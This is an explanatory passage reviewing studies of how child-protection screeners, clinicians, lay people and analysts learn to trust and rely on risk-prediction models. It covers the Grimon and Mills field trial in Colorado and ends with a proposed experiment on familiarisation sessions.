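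Acting on a prediction can also change the predicted outcome. If a high score leads to a visit, and the visit to useful help, the child may come to no harm and the prediction will look wrong. If the model predicts removal from home, the visit may instead help make the prediction look right, because investigators recommend removals.

A judge can find out whether a defendant will return to court only by releasing him, and a lender can find out whether an applicant will repay only by making the loan. A judge who detains everyone with a high risk score therefore never learns which of them would have returned. Because courts and lenders mostly see what happens to people with low risk scores, they can discover that a low score was wrong but seldom that a high score was.

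### Screeners meeting a score for the first time

Starting in December 2019, Zytek and colleagues worked for a year with 19 social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county that was introducing a risk model. The model was trained on 461 facts about children and families, such as ages and past referrals, and gave each child a score from 1 to 20.

The first exercise with the model closely resembled a familiarisation session. The participants formed three teams, and each team decided on seven to nine of the county's real past referrals after seeing the model's scores. They discussed each case for five to ten minutes, as they would at work. The researchers do not report telling the teams how the cases turned out.

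Afterwards all three teams had reservations. They tended to disregard the score when it conflicted with their own view, and one team said it did not know enough about the score's meaning to use it accurately. Disagreement was occasionally useful, as when a surprisingly high score led one team to look again at a family's history. However, these experienced screeners had not learned what the score was for from seven to nine examples without explanations.

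The researchers then built Sibyl, a display of the facts that raised or lowered each score. They tested it with 13 of the screeners and 12 data and social scientists who had no screening experience. Participants watched a short video about the display and then received seven cases. After each case, they rated how much they trusted the prediction and how much the score had affected their decision.

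Screeners said they had used the model "a lot" or "a great deal" in 15.6% of cases, compared with 46.4% for non-experts. One non-expert had no idea what was happening in a case and deferred to the model completely. Zytek and colleagues pooled the ratings from all seven cases, so the results do not show whether trust or use grew as people gained experience.

The researchers asked screeners what made them trust the model more or less. The most common reason for trusting it, given in 10 of 41 answers, was that the score agreed with the screener's own view. This fits Lu and Yin's finding about what people do when they get no feedback.

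The cases could not have included outcomes because the researchers had combined real callers' accounts with computer-generated facts about the child and family to protect families' privacy. Some screeners complained of discrepancies between the referral and the tool's information, so part of their distrust may have come from the study materials.

The researchers had also designed a display of similar past cases with their full histories, but the screeners did not want it during live decisions. Their profession discourages deciding one case by its resemblance to another, because this can lead to bias and self-fulfilling prophecies. Worked examples encourage this kind of reasoning, and Mozannar's teaching algorithm assumes that people reason this way. A supervisor who uses past referrals in training should therefore tell screeners that these cases are meant to teach them about the model, not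 about families. The screeners were more positive about a display of how often children with each score had later left home, which they thought too detailed for live use but possibly useful in training.

### Learning on the job in Allegheny County

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used a risk model to help screen referrals since 2016, so its workers have had much more exposure to the model than any experiment could offer. In *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022), Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues describe interviewing these workers and watching them make decisions. They found that the workers had had little or no opportunity to learn about the model or how to work with it, which limited their ability to judge when to rely on it.

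The interviews did not measure how accurate the workers' trust was, and there was no trained group for comparison. They do suggest that years of daily use cannot replace training. This may be partly because a worker can see thousands of scores without finding out the outcomes, and so learn little about which scores were right.

Kawakami and colleagues also found that the workers were concerned with a child's immediate safety, while the model predicted indirect signs of risk over a much longer period. This makes it hard to decide what should count as the right answer in a practice case. Suppose a screener investigates a child with a low score, finds an urgent danger, and arranges help that allows the child to stay at home. A supervisor who judges by whether the child was removed from home will tell the screener that the low score was right and the visit unnecessary. As Kawakami and colleagues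 point out, judging workers by the model's own target assumes that they should learn to make decisions that match the model's predictions.

The researchers began designing training with the workers and sketched two exercises. In one, workers make decisions on real historical cases with the model's predictions and get immediate feedback. In the other, they guess the model's score and find out how close they were. This second exercise is forward prediction, which can be done without knowing how the cases turned out. Both exercises were at an early stage, and there were no results on what people learned from them. The researchers did not plan to introduce the training in the county, and expected the work to reveal a need for different kinds of tools.

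### A field experiment with 4,681 children

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) provides the best evidence on risk predictions in daily use. It reports a randomised trial that ran for 17 months from November 2020 in one of Colorado's largest counties and covered 4,681 children and about 170 workers. Teams of around five people discussed each referral and decided together whether to investigate. For randomly chosen households, they could also consult a model's risk score from 1 to 20. The group that developed this model also developed the one in the Sibyl study.

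Before the trial, the workers were trained with examples so that they would not decide on the score alone. The score was based on a family's history and not on the new allegation. A child with no history could therefore score low even if the caller clearly described sexual abuse, which the law requires the agency to investigate, while a child with a long history could score high even if the new allegation did not amount to abuse or neglect. Teaching screeners what the score leaves out is especially useful because they can apply it to every referral, including kinds they have never seen.

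The scale may have caused confusion. A score of 15 out of 20 meant a 14% chance of removal, though it might suggest 75%, and a score of 20 meant 48%. The display showed these probabilities, and the workers knew that the risk did not rise evenly with the score, but they seem to have mentioned only the score in their discussions.

Grimon and Mills tracked the children in statewide hospital records, which covered them whether or not the agency had investigated. They counted six kinds of visit that often accompany abuse or neglect and combined them into an index of harm.

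| Outcome after the first 30 days | Average without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority admissions | 0.543 per child | −13% | 0.112 |
| Injury admissions | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visits | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Visits related to drugs or alcohol | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Intentional injuries | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |
| Diagnosed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |
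| Combined index of harm | 0 | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
| Share of children in the worst 1% | 1.5% | −60% | 0.004 |

All six kinds of visit became less common, but none of the changes was significant at the 5% level. The abstract highlights a 21% drop in injury admissions, but a rough calculation from the standard error gives a 95% confidence interval of about −43% to +2%. The combined index just reached significance. Grimon and Mills had chosen its six parts before the trial, but not how to combine them, and they had not registered the analysis of the worst 1% in advance. The trial is good evidence that the score helped children, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

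### Better decisions without following the score

The workers achieved this without following the score's suggestions. They investigated about 30% of referrals whether or not they could see the score. Without the scores, they were hardly more likely to investigate high-scoring children than others, and seeing the scores barely changed this. A researcher who measured reliance as the tendency to investigate high-scoring children would have concluded that the teams ignored the model.

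Teams nevertheless made better choices about which children to investigate when they had the score. Investigators recorded injuries in about 11% of the children they visited when teams had seen the score, and in 6% when teams had decided without it. Among the children whom teams decided not to investigate, the index of harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the score was available (p ≈ 0.07).

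Among children with the highest score, 20, whom teams chose not to investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the teams had not seen the score, but only 0.1 above when they had. The difference was not quite significant (p = 0.07), but it suggests that seeing a score of 20 helped workers recognise which of these children they could safely leave alone, and so when to override the score.

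The teams' notes offer a possible explanation. When the score was available, the teams were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about 4 points more likely to use words about time, such as "new" or "previous". Grimon and Mills suggest that the score summarised the family's past and freed the teams to consider what had changed. The benefits were also concentrated in complicated referrals, such as those with uncertain wording in the notes. Both findings are only suggestive, because the researchers could not observe what the workers were thinking and the changes in wording were small.

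The trial varied whether a team could see a family's score, but the same trained workers handled families with and without visible scores, so the trial does not show what the training contributed. These workers consulted the score in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available, whereas the Sibyl teams had often dismissed theirs. Training, encouragement from managers or months of use could each explain the difference.

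Grimon and Mills also looked for learning during the trial. The reduction in harm was similar for children who entered in the first, second and third quarters. There was no reduction for those who entered in the last quarter, perhaps because they could be followed only briefly. Grimon and Mills regard the steady effect as consistent with no learning, although the estimates are imprecise.

Two kinds of learning could also have cancelled each other out. Workers who became better at using the score would have widened the gap between the two groups of families, while workers who applied what they learned from it to families without a score would have narrowed it. The trial lasted 17 months and the score covered the next two years, so workers could not have seen any low score fully confirmed. At the end of the trial, supervisors still correctly recalled that the model summarised only a family's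 history, which suggests that this part of their mental model had lasted.

### Lay people judging defendants and borrowers

A more accurate risk prediction does not necessarily lead to a better decision. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, raise the possibility that such predictions make people pay more attention to reducing risk at the expense of other values. Seeing a score would then affect the threshold for acting as well as the estimated risk. If a screener starts out considering a missed case of harm three times as bad as a needless investigation, and weeks of looking at risk scores lead her to consider it five times as bad, her threshold for investigating falls from 25% to about 17%. She will then investigate more families even if her risk estimates stay the same. A practice session full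 of cases in which children were harmed might have a similar effect.

In experiments published in 2019, the same two researchers tested whether lay people could judge a risk model's accuracy. Online workers estimated how likely defendants were to miss their trial or be arrested again before it, or how likely loan applicants were to default. Some also saw a prediction from a model trained on past cases. The workers had a financial incentive to report their true beliefs. Afterwards, they estimated how well they and the model had done.

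They could not judge either accurately. In the experiment on defendants, participants who saw the model's predictions still did worse than the model alone. In both settings, people did not adjust their reliance on the model to how well it performed. The researchers tried several ways of presenting the predictions and structuring the task. Some improved people's estimates, but none solved these problems. The researchers did not vary how participants were prepared, so the experiments do not show whether a familiarisation session would have helped.

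The model also led people to raise their estimates of risk for Black defendants and lower them for white defendants. The child-protection trial found signs of a change in the opposite direction. Without the score, teams investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children, but with it they investigated both groups at similar rates. Only 170 of the children were Black, so the size of that change is very uncertain. The two studies also involved different kinds of people and tasks, and neither shows what would happen in another agency.

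### Repeated feedback on credit ratings

People can come to rely more on an AI system's advice when they see results. *The Confidence Equation*, in the Journal of Management Studies, summarises six studies in which people estimated companies' credit ratings. In each of 30 rounds, spread over three sessions, participants made an estimate, saw an AI system's advice and could then revise their answer. They also received feedback on how accurate they and the system had been.

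Over the three sessions, participants' first estimates moved closer to the system's, their accuracy improved and they relied more on its advice, though they never deferred to it completely. Most final answers lay between the person's first estimate and the advice, and closer to the first estimate. Full-time employees behaved much like the other participants.

The growth in reliance is hard to interpret because the summary contains no effect sizes and no mention of a group without feedback. Participants may have learned how good the system was, or become better at rating companies. If the researchers measured reliance as a share of the gap between the first estimate and the advice, it could also rise without participants moving any further towards the advice. A person who starts 10 points away from the system and moves 3 points has covered 30% of the gap. If practice later brings her first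 estimate to within 5 points, the same 3-point move covers 60%.

Participants who moved further towards the advice made smaller errors. This shows that the advice was good on average, but not that people could tell when it was bad.

In one variation, participants also saw the company's rating from the previous year. They became much more likely to follow the system when its advice was close to that rating, but returned to their own judgement when the two conflicted. A screener might react similarly to a family's history. But if the model has already used that history, a match between the history and the score is weak evidence that the score is right, because both come from the same facts.

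### One demonstration and four patients

Medical studies have mostly tested explanations and displays, and have given every participant a short introduction. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) used QCancer, a tool that estimates a patient's risk of cancer from facts such as age, smoking and symptoms. Their results cover 94 members of the public and 69 medical students in the UK. Each person saw one demonstration and then four invented patients, two at low risk and two at high risk. The cutoff between low and high was 3%, the risk at which UK guidelines recommend a referral.

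The researchers compared charts of Shapley values, the method from the loan experiment, with a simpler explanation. The simpler method changes one fact about the patient at a time to a healthy baseline and shows how much the predicted risk would fall. One invented patient, a 65-year-old smoker with indigestion and trouble swallowing, had a predicted risk of 31.9%. That risk would have been 30.8 percentage points lower without the trouble swallowing, or 28.7 points lower if the patient had been 40.

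For this patient, the six largest effects add up to about 108 points, more than three times the whole risk, so these figures are not shares of it. Because the facts reinforce each other, changing any one of the most important ones removes most of the risk. A reader who takes the figures as shares will misunderstand them, and is unlikely to notice after only one demonstration.

Many participants misunderstood the percentages. When they had to pick the correct description from four options, their estimated success rates ranged from about 24% to 39%, compared with 25% for guessing. Only the medical students did reliably better than chance, and only with the simpler explanations. Yet participants' average ratings of their own understanding ranged from 5.5 to 6.8 out of 10.

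Both groups rated the simpler explanations slightly higher for trust than the Shapley charts, by about 0.4 points out of 10. They were rating the explanation, not the risk prediction. The study did not measure reliance, and because the patients were invented, there were no outcomes to show. An agency can therefore learn from it which display people prefer after a minimal introduction, but not whether they know when to believe the risk prediction.

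Rago and colleagues also describe an earlier study of family doctors who used the same tool. Seeing its estimate changed the doctors' inclination to refer a patient 26% of the time, but reversed their decision only 3% of the time. The changed decisions followed clinical guidelines more closely. A questionnaire about inclinations would have greatly overstated the tool's effect on decisions.

### Ten clinicians, ten responses

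Averages can also hide large differences between users. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues studied nine sonographers, who specialise in ultrasound scans, and one doctor training in obstetrics. The clinicians used images of the fetal head to estimate how far a pregnancy had advanced. As with a risk prediction, they had to decide how far to believe a model, though the task itself did not involve predicting risk.

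Each clinician judged 65 images alone, then 65 with the model's predictions, and then 65 with predictions and explanations, with at least a day between stages. They received written instructions and demonstration videos for every stage. The researchers describe no feedback on the true age. They measured reliance with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate)

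A clinician who first says 30 weeks, sees the model's estimate of 26 and settles on 27 has a weight of advice of 3/4. A value of 0 would mean she kept her own estimate, and 1 would mean she adopted the model's.

| | Alone | With predictions | With explanations too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Estimates within the model's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
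| "I trust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | – | 3.3 | 3.0 |

The predictions clearly helped the clinicians, but the changes after they saw the explanations were too small to distinguish from chance. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better, on average, by accepting every prediction.

Individual results varied much more. With explanations, one clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, and their average error fell by 7.1 days. Another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%, and their average error rose by 4.4 days. This second clinician wrote that the explanations had made them lose interest in the algorithm's predictions and stop revealing them. Two others always agreed with the model in both stages. Neither experience nor earlier opinions about AI predicted who would benefit from the explanations.

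Nicolson and colleagues also measured appropriate reliance. They counted a clinician as relying on the model if the clinician's final estimate moved at all towards the model's, and counted that reliance as appropriate if the model's estimate was closer to the truth than the clinician's first estimate. The clinicians relied appropriately for 66% of images with predictions and 69% with explanations. This measure doesn't require deciding how large an error makes an estimate "wrong", but it treats a one-day shift the same as complete acceptance.

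The clinicians became more accurate with the model, but after the study they were less comfortable with using such a model in their own practice. Their average comfort rating fell from 4.3 to 3.5 out of 5. They received no feedback, so they may not have known how much the model had helped. Everyone went through the stages in the same order, so practice and tiredness may have contributed to the results.

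A newer system produced a different mismatch between how users felt and how they performed. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool called AICare with 16 clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics. AICare shows how a patient's risk has changed over time and which facts influenced the prediction, along with a recommendation written by a language model. Each clinician worked both with and without the tool, in a balanced order.

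With AICare, the clinicians found the work less demanding (p = 0.023) and felt more confident in their diagnoses (p = 0.018), but their accuracy was about the same. Sixteen people are too few to rule out a modest change in accuracy. Senior clinicians explored the data more actively and used it to challenge the system, while junior ones used the system to organise their own analysis. Zhu and colleagues concluded from interviews that clinicians build trust by checking the system's reasoning against their own. Checking is probably better than trusting a score alone, but a clinician who checks only whether the reasoning sounds right can still accept a plausible mistake.

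### Who varied the familiarisation?

None of these studies randomly assigned people to different familiarisation sessions. They gave everyone the same introduction, or almost none, and varied something else:

| Study | Familiarisation | Outcomes shown | Trust or reliance measured | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zytek and colleagues, team exercise | 7–9 past cases per team | None described | Neither; interviews about use | No comparison |
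| Zytek and colleagues, Sibyl | Short video, then 7 cases | No | Trust and self-reported use | Screeners and non-experts |
| Kawakami and colleagues | Little or none, despite years of use | No feedback exercise | Neither; interviews | No comparison |
| Grimon and Mills | Training with examples | None alongside the score | Use of the score, and decisions | Score available or not |
| Journal of Management Studies | 30 rounds over three sessions | Yes | Reliance | Kinds of AI and extra information |
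| Rago and colleagues | One demonstration, then 4 cases | No | Trust in the explanation | Kinds of explanation |
| Nicolson and colleagues | Instructions and videos, then 65 images per stage | None described | Both | Predictions and explanations |

Zhu and colleagues likewise compared work with and without the tool rather than different ways of introducing it. The credit-rating studies come closest to testing familiarisation because they followed people as their experience grew, but everyone gained that experience, so there was no group without it for comparison. The skin-lesion study did randomly vary the introduction, but its participants were lay people.

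An agency the size of the one in the child-protection trial could run the missing experiment. It could randomly give some workers a session with outcomes and others a session of the same length without them, and then ask everyone to do error prediction on new past cases with hospital records. Suppose that workers' scores on this test have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and the agency wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 points. The number of workers needed in each group is:

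n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (15/10)² ≈ 36

That makes 72 of the roughly 170 workers in the trial. They would have to take the test individually, because workers who had different sessions would influence each other in a team. Showing that the session also protects children would be much harder, since even a trial with 4,681 children could only just detect the effect of the score itself.
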